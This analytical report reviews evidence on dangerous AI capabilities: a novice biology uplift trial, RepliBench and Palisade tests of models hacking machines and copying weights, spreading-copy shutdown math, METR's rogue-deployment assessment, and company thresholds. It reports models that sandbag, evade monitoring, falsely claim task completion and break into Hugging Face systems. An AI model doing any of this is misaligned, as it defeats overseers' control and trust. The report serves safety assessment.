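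Practical reasons also favour starting with novices. A researcher who helped run the trial, writing for METR (2026), agrees that studies of expert teams are essential but expects them to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when people are attempting something new than when they are following an established procedure, and research on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. The researcher recommends piloting expert studies now, and accepts much of the critics' point by treating the novice trial as covering one threat among several.

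Training may not remove the gap between written work and laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it at the bench. The report concerns ordinary research, where the main problem may be how long an experiment takes rather than how to do it. It is still evidence against assuming that anyone with training will turn better advice directly into better experiments.

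### How quickly the result goes out of date

Four leading models came out during the trial, according to METR. Active Site gave the AI group access to new releases as they appeared, so participants finished with somewhat better tools than they started with. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then the models that participants had used for most of the trial were no longer the best available, and by December they were more than a year old. On the virology test, the best published score had risen almost 14 points since o3.

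Lack of manual skill was probably not the only reason novices failed, so those extra points could matter. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and coped better with badly written questions. If all 60 people in the AI group who started the part the researchers examined had made the right choices, and had then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic and covers only one part of the workflow. Completing the whole core would also require success at the other parts.

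Forecasters expect a much smaller change. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core workflow in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 predictions lay between 6% and 7.5%. This close agreement shows how strongly the trial shaped opinion, but a single repeat would be a poor test of the predictions, because chance alone would typically move the figure for a group of 77 by about three percentage points. The predictions predate the reanalysis, so they could not reflect its findings about bad advice.

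As of early December, no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, so there is no direct way to choose between these expectations. Researchers have organised large uplift studies of newer models in other formats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that compared access to a pre-release model with access to the internet. It recruited 527 teams of non-specialists, divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and three experimental groups. An even split would leave about 44 teams in each group for each topic, fewer than Active Site had, so the study may be too small to detect a moderate effect on any one topic.

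METR's author would like to see laboratory trials about every six months, to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. A trial could not clear each model in advance, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The author puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and considers skilled staff the scarcer resource, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which is possible for a model the company runs itself but not for an open-weight one.

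Active Site's comparison between groups should become outdated sooner than its control group's 6.6% completion rate. The comparison describes mid-2025 models and the habits of people who had mostly just learned to use them, while the control group's rate does not depend on any model. Researchers could repeat the trial with the same tasks and compare a new AI group with both the old control group and a new one. If 20% of the new AI group finished, they would know that novices had gained something substantial. Before the trial, nobody could have drawn that conclusion with confidence, because expert estimates of the control group's rate ranged from 8% to 30%.

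## RepliBench and the parts of autonomous replication

In autonomous replication the AI system does all the work itself, so researchers can test models directly instead of recruiting people to use them. AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark from April 2025, divides the work into four parts:

- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
- obtaining model weights, meaning getting its own weights out of the environment that holds them
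- replicating onto computers, meaning setting up a working copy on a new system
- persistence, meaning keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for a long time

AISI derived this list using a modified form of fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts from an accident, asks what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeats the question for each answer until the remaining events are simple enough to study one at a time. Here the accident is a model replicating by itself, and AISI turned the simplest events into tests. *RepliBench* has 86 tasks grouped into 20 families, which can include easier and harder versions of a task. One family tests whether a model can open an account with a cloud provider, and another tests whether a copy it has set up can make further copies. Google DeepMind's 2024 self-proliferation tests had tested some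 of the same abilities with ten tasks.

### Results in April and in the third quarter of 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the paper, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families and on the hardest versions of 9. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model could reach 50% by succeeding in 6.7% of its attempts.

Suppose a system has a 6.7% chance per attempt at each of four independent stages. If it gets one attempt at each stage, it completes all four in about one run in 50,000. If it gets ten attempts at each, it completes all four in about one run in 16. Which figure is more realistic depends on the consequences of failure. A rejected account application may matter little, but a failed attempt by the system to take its own weights could alert the developer's staff.

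| Part | April 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Good at buying computing power, some success at raising money, complete failure at identity checks | Best results |
| Obtaining weights | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences | Not singled out |
| Replicating onto computers | Weak overall | Among the worst results |
| Persistence | Struggled to set up lasting deployments | Among the worst results |

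The identity checks imitated the "know your customer" checks that financial firms use. The models failed these checks, so AISI concluded that they would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system without a person's help. AISI expected later models to do substantially better on the identity checks, because AI image generation had improved since the tests.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported how scores on 11 of the 20 families had changed over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter, the five strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money and worst at copying and persistence.

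These results are compatible with the April finding, even though identity checks belong to obtaining resources, which was now the strongest part. The April finding concerns one family of tasks, while the later one is an average over many. A model that scores 90% on five families and zero on a sixth averages 75%, which could still be its best part. The order of the parts had also hardly changed, since models in April already did well at obtaining computing power and poorly at copying and persistence. The later results don't show that models had learned to pass identity checks. AISI still named the checks among the abilities that replication requires but didn't score them separately, so outsiders can't tell whether its forecast came true.

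The average of 75% would be misleading whether or not a system had to pass an identity check. If it did, its chance of obtaining resources would be zero. If it had another way to get them, such as a human accomplice, the failed task family would be irrelevant and 90% would be the better estimate.

AISI does not appear to have published RepliBench scores for 2026 models. Evidence on newer models comes from other tests, most of which measure whether a model can do several parts in one run.

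### What failure at one part can rule out

RepliBench tests the parts separately because AISI wanted evidence for safety arguments in which a developer shows that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. If every part is necessary, a model that fails one of them can't replicate autonomously. AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes every part can carry out the whole process, and the test results wouldn't show this.

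Simple probability limits show how unequal the two kinds of evidence are. A model can't complete the whole task more often than it completes the part it fails most often, even if the parts aren't independent. The lower limit on its success rate for the whole task depends on how far the failures could be spread over different runs. The table assumes four parts with equal success rates.

| Success at each part | Lowest possible for the whole | If the parts are independent | Highest possible |
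|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 60% | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 99% | 96% | 96% | 99% |

If a model passes each part 10% of the time, it can complete the whole task at most 10% of the time. At 60% per part, close to the best scores of summer 2025, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The lower limit rises above zero only when the model passes each part more than 75% of the time. Even then, the calculation assumes that a model in a real attempt would reach each part in as good a position as the testers gave it.

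The upper limit also depends on assumptions, most importantly that each part is necessary. AISI limits its claim to "the model we are considering", meaning its own breakdown of the task. An open-weight model doesn't have to get its weights out of a secure environment, because anyone can download them. A system that spread to other people's computers instead of renting its own would not need to open an account, so failing an identity check would not stop it. For an open-weight system that spread this way, two of RepliBench's four parts would no longer be barriers, and we could infer nothing from low scores on them about whether it could replicate.

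The argument also assumes that the models performed as well as they could. AISI saw some claim to have finished a task when they had done nothing, and others refuse after noticing that they were in a simulation. Some skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious or stopped early despite instructions to continue. A developer can't treat such failures as proof of inability, because a version with less safety training might try harder and succeed. Human help would also weaken the argument. AISI warned that the full ability could soon emerge if models improved on their remaining weak points or had a person's help.

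### What simulated services leave out

AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. This kept the tests safe and repeatable, but a simulated cloud provider applies the same rules every time, while staff at a real one investigate odd accounts, respond to complaints and change their checks after a fraud. AISI notes that a system in the real world would also have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. The tests score the actions separately, so a success that would attract attention can count as much as one that would go unnoticed.

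Persistence is especially hard to simulate because it depends on time. A deployment with a 99% chance of surviving each day has a 74% chance of lasting a month and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. A test that ends after a few hours can show whether a model can set up a deployment meant to last, but it can't distinguish a daily survival rate of 99% from one of 99.99%.

AISI regards its tasks as, on balance, simplified versions of the real ones, although a model that recognises a simulation may refuse to continue. In December 2025, AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without instructions.

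### Claims that models had already copied themselves

Four months before RepliBench, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI systems built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves. In March 2025, the same group published *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* and claimed it was the first end-to-end test. A month later, RepliBench found that even the best models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

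The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the whole task. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that the March test gave the AI system direct access to the machine that would hold the copy. With that access, one 32-billion-parameter model succeeded 70% of the time. This is good evidence about copying, but a system on the open internet would first need to gain such access, and the test did not measure how often it could.

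The same objection applies to *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which the agents worked on a computer cluster they had permission to manage. Over half of the models tried to replicate themselves when the service they ran came under pressure. But the agents had jobs such as balancing the service's load, and starting extra copies of a program is an ordinary way to do that. The result is a reason to limit how many copies an agent may start, but it is weak evidence that the agents were trying to escape anyone's control.

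These experiments still had some value as early warnings. They showed that by early 2025 a modest open-weight model could set up a copy of itself under easy conditions, while RepliBench's harder tasks made copying look like one of the main obstacles.

### Complete attempts in 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research answered the objection about access by making the agent break into the target machine on its own. The agent then had to copy a model's files there and run the copy. They tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and recorded how far each run got, so their results show which stage held each generation back.

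| Model | Released | Took control of the target | Copied the weights across | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Each is based on 36 or 37 attempts, enough to show that the rise from 16% to 81% was not due to chance.

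In 2025 almost every failure came after the break-in, which agrees with AISI's finding that copying was then among the parts models were weakest at. This obstacle had largely disappeared, at least on this target, by Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5. The middle column gave some warning, since Opus 4.5 already moved the weights across in most runs, although its rate of complete success had risen by only ten percentage points. The final rate alone gave little warning for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 produced no working copy in 47 attempts and GPT-5.1 none in 85, but GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in 33% of attempts.

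Models can also score much higher on separate parts of replication than on the whole sequence. Two models passed 60% on AISI's selected tasks in the summer of 2025, while Opus 4 and GPT-5, which came out between May and August, completed 6% and 0% of Palisade's full sequence. The tasks differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure, but lower scores on the full sequence are what we would expect when every step has to succeed.

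Palisade made the target easy. It had one simple flaw, no defences, and the specialised chips that a large model needs, and the agent's instructions named it. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. The Claude models copied an open-weight model's files because they had no access to their own. The experiment therefore did not test whether a closed model could obtain its own weights, or whether any model could keep its copy running once someone tried to remove it.

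For a population of copies to spread, each copy must also be able to make more. When Air and colleagues required the first agent's copy to launch the next attack without help from the testing software, an open-weight model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. In a separate demonstration, a smaller model copied itself through a chain of four machines on three continents in under three hours, from a single instruction. That demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

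The security-test incidents of summer 2026, including those in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*, are evidence only about whether an agent can reach computers beyond its own. They don't show that it could obtain its own weights, run them on those computers or keep them running.

### Small models and Anthropic's forecast

Most of Palisade's agents needed expensive chips, so few computers could hold a copy. In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of whether smaller models might spread among cheap household devices instead. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. AISI had warned about this pattern when it declined to treat success at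 every part as success at the whole task.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports the result of the complete test, run on a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Five trials leave the true success rate very uncertain, since a model that succeeded 40% of the time would do at least this well about 9% of the time.

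Zhou and Freeman forecast that, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. This forecast is unusually easy to check because it specifies a date, a test and a result to match. But matching GLM-5.2 would only show success on tests that Anthropic itself calls simplified. Zhou and Freeman also say that small self-replicating systems "may be possible soon after", but they give no date or probability for this.

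Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had started the AI programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", Kurtzer wrote, and even then it had not demonstrated what the headline claimed. The objection about instructions matters least, because a test of whether a model can spread has to ask it to. It would matter if Anthropic had claimed that models spread of their own accord, which AISI had found no evidence of by December 2025. The lack of logins is a more serious limitation, because the model did not have to gain access to each machine. GLM-5.2's result is therefore evidence about copying and coordination between machines, much like the March 2025 result, but with seven targets instead of one.

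### How hard a spreading system would be to shut down

Air and colleagues describe METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" as treating AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. The severity of that threat depends largely on what would limit the number of copies and whether people could remove copies faster than they multiplied.

Some people expect shutdown to be easy because the best models are so large that they have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and switch them off. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that a model as powerful as Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Other experts noted that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract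 attention. Watkins was more concerned about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks, which he considered more realistic.

Air and colleagues reply that defenders would have to disable every copy to stop a population of them. They also expect copies to appear faster than people could respond by hand. In their tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. This comparison overstates how fast the whole process would be, because the 30 to 60 minutes don't include finding the next suitable machine, which Air and colleagues regard as the hardest stage.

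Zhou and Freeman expect a system built on small models to spread more slowly, with the number of devices doubling every few days. Suppose the doubling time is three days when nobody removes copies. A single copy would become a thousand in about 30 days and a million in about 60, as long as there were enough vulnerable devices. If defenders removed each copy after ten days on average, the number would still double about every 5.3 days. The number would shrink only if they cut the average life of a copy below about 4.3 days.

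Slow growth therefore gives defenders weeks to react if they notice the infection. A company can watch its network and rebuild infected machines within days, but the owner of a television box is unlikely to know that it is infected. No company can withdraw an open-weight model from devices that already hold it. Even without any defence, growth would eventually stop as vulnerable devices ran out, though perhaps only after a very large number had been infected.

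The two sides are partly talking about different systems. A large model is more capable but can run in few places and is easier to spot, while a small one could run in many more places but can't yet complete the sequence. Shutdown remains comparatively easy as long as no model is both small enough to spread widely and capable enough to do so. If Anthropic's forecast is right, that period may be short, so the best small model's score on a complete test is a better warning sign than the score of the best model overall.

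An AI system could also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company that built it, where it would not have to raise money or move its weights elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR judged that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", or groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that the agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

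METR relied partly on information from the companies, which could redact what they had shared or leave the exercise without public notice. Its judgement still agrees with AISI's 2025 results that persistence is the difficult step, although the two used different methods and METR examined newer models. In a developer's own data centre, people also have the greatest advantage at this step, because they control the machines. METR expected the agents to become substantially better within months at making such deployments robust, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

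## Capability thresholds that companies set in advance

AI companies publish their own forecasts in the frameworks that commit them to stronger protections once a model reaches a capability threshold. The thresholds have no dates, but they show which abilities a company expects to become dangerous and what evidence it would accept that one has become dangerous. Unlike most outside forecasters, the company also has to act on its forecast.

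### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be new, meaning people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021. In May, OpenAI (2026) said this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

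Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on them in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
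| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training enough help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without a person |

A model at the High level needs protections before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate protections.

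A model can reach the High threshold for cybersecurity by automating one part of the attack chain, finding and exploiting flaws. The High threshold for biology covers the whole task, because it requires that a novice be able to create a biological threat.

The biological threshold measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. This fixed baseline keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed. If each of ten models made novices 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, none would look much more dangerous than its predecessor, but the ten gains together would multiply the success rate by about 2.6.

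### The Critical rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its models might soon reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. It placed GPT-5.6, released in July, below the Critical threshold, saying that the GPT-5.6 models could find flaws and produce pieces of an attack but could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

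On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Existing tests were of limited use for this decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and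 a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

This is strong evidence that AI had removed much of the difficulty of finding and exploiting flaws, but it doesn't meet the threshold's exact wording. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention, while OpenAI's published examples cover only a few systems. OpenAI says Astra can do this work without a person guiding each step, which is a weaker claim than no intervention at all. It gave no example of the other route to Critical, a complete new attack from a broad goal. OpenAI's framework allows the company to judge all the evidence together, and the company seems to have done so here.

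OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's decision to rate both as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI called them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, so a lower rating than GPT-6 Astra's would have been hard to justify. OpenAI's cheaper line had gone from below Critical to Critical in about four months.

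Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results, which added evidence about complete attacks, but only from tests that effectively started with a foothold in an undefended network. The evidence for a Critical rating is therefore stronger on finding and exploiting flaws than on complete attacks, though either capability is enough for the rating.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

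Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger biological protections, though it had not concluded that the model was over the threshold that required them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set this threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, Anthropic had said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need these protections. They included filters aimed at a narrow range of weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

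Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. This was a large effect on written plans, but the trial did not show that a novice could carry one out.

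OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. It warned in June that its models might reach High in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent with that rating. A month later, it wrote that it had decided to "treat" its GPT-5 reasoning model as High, as it had with ChatGPT Agent. News reports that a model was "rated High" can leave unclear whether the company was taking a precaution or had found that the model reached the threshold.

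Active Site's trial with novices, which ran that same summer, was inconclusive, so the companies' decisions are poor evidence that AI had already enabled novices to do the laboratory work. The trial doesn't show, however, that the companies were wrong to act.

### Why a company may be unable to rule out a threshold

A test that can rule out a dangerous ability often can't confirm it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is over a threshold, and it has an easy test that 99% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe models would pass. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops to about 0.1%, and the company can release it with some confidence.

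As models improve, safe ones start to pass too. If 95% of safe models would now pass, a pass raises the probability only from 10% to about 10.4%. The company has learned almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous, but it no longer has the failing score that would have reassured it. Once a test is saturated, a careful company has to act on its uncertainty or find a harder test. By 2026, leading models outscored every virologist in SecureBio's comparison, so companies could no longer rely on that test for reassurance about written troubleshooting.

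Demanding tests are much easier to arrange in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in 25 days because its researchers could let Astra look for real software flaws and report them to the software's maintainers. In biology, researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes and long trials.

Those trials would also need to be very large to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Suppose 6.6% of people succeeded with or without AI, the same rate as in Active Site's internet group. Researchers would need about 460 people per group, six times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance that their 95% confidence interval excluded a doubling.

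When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described the same problem. The company's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. It had supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models had already overtaken the ones tested.

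Low scores are also becoming weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold, because the model might deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and its scores on tests for High biological capability fell slightly, though there is no direct evidence that it held back. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached Critical in biology but is not confident, partly because it might have underperformed deliberately. OpenAI's framework says that if testers can't overcome such behaviour, they should assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability, which makes a threshold harder to rule out even when scores are low.

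### Google DeepMind's alert levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs its thresholds, called critical capability levels, with lower alert levels in its tests, to give the company a warning before a model reaches a threshold. A model that passes an alert level may not be dangerous yet, but a successor could reach the threshold before the next round of testing. In the September 2025 version, the biological threshold concerned help that would let people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale.

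The gap between the alert level and the threshold has to cover both the time between tests and the time needed to prepare protections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, the company tests every three months, and protections take four months to build. The alert level should then be 45, seven months of progress below the threshold. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, a model could score just under 45 at one test and its successor almost 75 at the next, leaving the company about two weeks to build protections that take four months.

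When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for help with cyberattacks in mid-2025, Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on protections. Gemini 3 Pro was still below the threshold itself in November. In August 2025, Google also reported an early warning in biology for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and strengthened its protections as a precaution.

The cyber alert gave Google at least several months of notice. The alert came from tests of separate skills, so a model that is better at combining its skills could become dangerous much sooner after such an alert.

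### How much notice the thresholds gave

The notice in the table runs from a company's public warning to its decision to treat a model as having reached the threshold.

| Threshold | Public warning | Decision | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | February 2025 | May 2025, not ruled out | About three months |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | June 2025 | July 2025, treated as High | About one month |
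| OpenAI, cyber (High) | December 2025 | February 2026, treated as High | About two months |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026, reached | 25 days |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Mid-2025 alert | Not reached by November 2025 | At least several months |

In each of the first four cases, the company had protections in place when it released the model. The most serious rating came with the shortest notice, although OpenAI's High rating in February was a looser warning seven months earlier.

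A company can give itself more time to prepare by delaying its own model. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It reported that in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters, account checks and monitoring, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

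Network defenders can't delay other developers' models. If open-weight models stayed as far behind as AISI found in July, one would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. OpenAI had less than four weeks after its 7 August announcement to protect its own model, but everyone else may have five to eight months from that date to prepare for an equally capable model without controls.

### Replication without a threshold

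OpenAI has not set a threshold for autonomous replication, so its framework provides no advance notice of it. The framework lists replication as a "research category", an area that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. OpenAI says this is because its account of how replication would lead to severe harm is not mature enough. It says it would respond to progress by making replication a tracked category, but it doesn't say what test result would trigger this.

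The definition also leaves out replication that depends on abilities OpenAI tracks in other categories. A system that spread by hacking into other computers, as the agents did in Palisade Research's experiment, would presumably fall under cybersecurity. That category could still trigger protections, but a cybersecurity test would not measure whether the system could keep its copies running.

The other two companies once had more specific triggers. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated early signs of self-replication as a reason for stronger protections. In 2024 the company replaced this with a threshold for automating AI research and a more general check on autonomy. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, but the September 2025 version did not. These changes look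 badly timed as forecasts, because Anthropic's models then improved quickly on Palisade's complete test. The remaining barriers, especially persistence, may matter more than copying. That could justify the changes better, but it is also a reason to set a threshold for persistence.

### Companies judging their own models

Critics object that companies decide whether their own models have reached a threshold, even though a high rating can delay a product. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior management, which decides with oversight from a board committee. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded in July the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

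OpenAI responds to the broader objection by saying that it publishes its reasoning and uses outside testers when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and plans to test other companies' leading models. But under the framework, OpenAI still decides when to ask for outside tests and what to do about the results.

The Critical rating is some evidence that companies don't always rate their models too low, because it delayed a major product and led to expensive protections. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But a company might also benefit from a reputation for powerful models, so a high rating doesn't prove that the company was impartial. Outside tests can show that a rating is too low or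 too high.

### Changing definitions and promises

A company can avoid reaching a threshold by rewriting it. Google DeepMind replaced its cost-based cyber threshold in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped persuasion from the tracked areas and moved nuclear risks and parts of autonomy into research categories. OpenAI also changed how it described High in cybersecurity. Its December 2025 warning included meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is a lower bar than automating them.

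The companies reply that their early definitions were rough and that they have to revise them as they learn how harm would happen. Fixing bad thresholds is reasonable, but each revision makes the earlier forecast harder to score. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is an exception. The two conditions OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026 were essentially the ones it had published in April 2025, so the rating tests a forecast that the company had not rewritten to fit the model.

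It is harder to check whether OpenAI kept its promises about what would follow. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, but two weeks later *Path to Astra* applied the threshold without mentioning a new version. OpenAI had also promised to halt development until it had specified adequate protections. On 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, and it announced the rating four days later. It kept that promise only if those requirements count as the standard it had in mind. As of 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it thought every such run should require, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

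Both OpenAI and Anthropic also leave room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may relax its protections if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that stopping alone while others continued could leave the world no safer. The argument has some force, but this flexibility makes a threshold a weaker guide to what a company will do, because the response depends on rivals as well as on the model.

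### Losing one stage before the whole task

A threshold based on completing a whole task can miss when AI makes a single stage easier. In July, GPT-5.6 could find flaws and build parts of attacks, but OpenAI rated it below Critical because it could not complete attacks on hardened targets. The next major model reached Critical within about two months. Anyone who tracked only the Critical threshold would have seen no change until then, even though AI had already made some of the hardest steps easier.

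OpenAI's lower threshold partly answers this objection, because a model reaches High if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws. GPT-5.6 therefore already had stronger protections than a model below High. In biology, OpenAI's threshold requires help with the whole task, but its tests cover five stages, from the first idea to release. They can show that one stage has become easier before a model reaches the threshold, if OpenAI publishes the results by stage and not just an overall rating.

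Even so, a model below the Critical level can do serious damage. Before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but these agents were still in testing. If a model can cause harm while its dangers are being tested, protections that begin only after the results are in will come too late.

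## Which forecasts held, and which signs came before a step fell

The table compares the main public forecasts and judgements about limiting stages with what happened. A stage counts as fallen here if AI completed it in a test.

| Stage or task | Who judged it, and when | Evidence | What happened | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's hacking challenges | Eight hired forecasters, 2024: more likely than not solved by the end of 2025 | Expert forecast | Unresolved. Gemini solved 11 of 13 medium challenges and 1 of 13 hard ones | About a year, if the forecast meant the medium set |
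| Completing a long simulated network attack | AISI, November 2025 and February 2026 | Time-horizon trend | Mythos Preview did it in April 2026 | None, as the trend pointed to a date years later |
| Taking over a hardened network | AISI, 2026: expected its range to last much longer | Testers' judgement | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run | None from the range itself |
| OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI, 7 August 2026: could not rule it out | Company tests | Reached, by OpenAI's account, on 1 September | 25 days |
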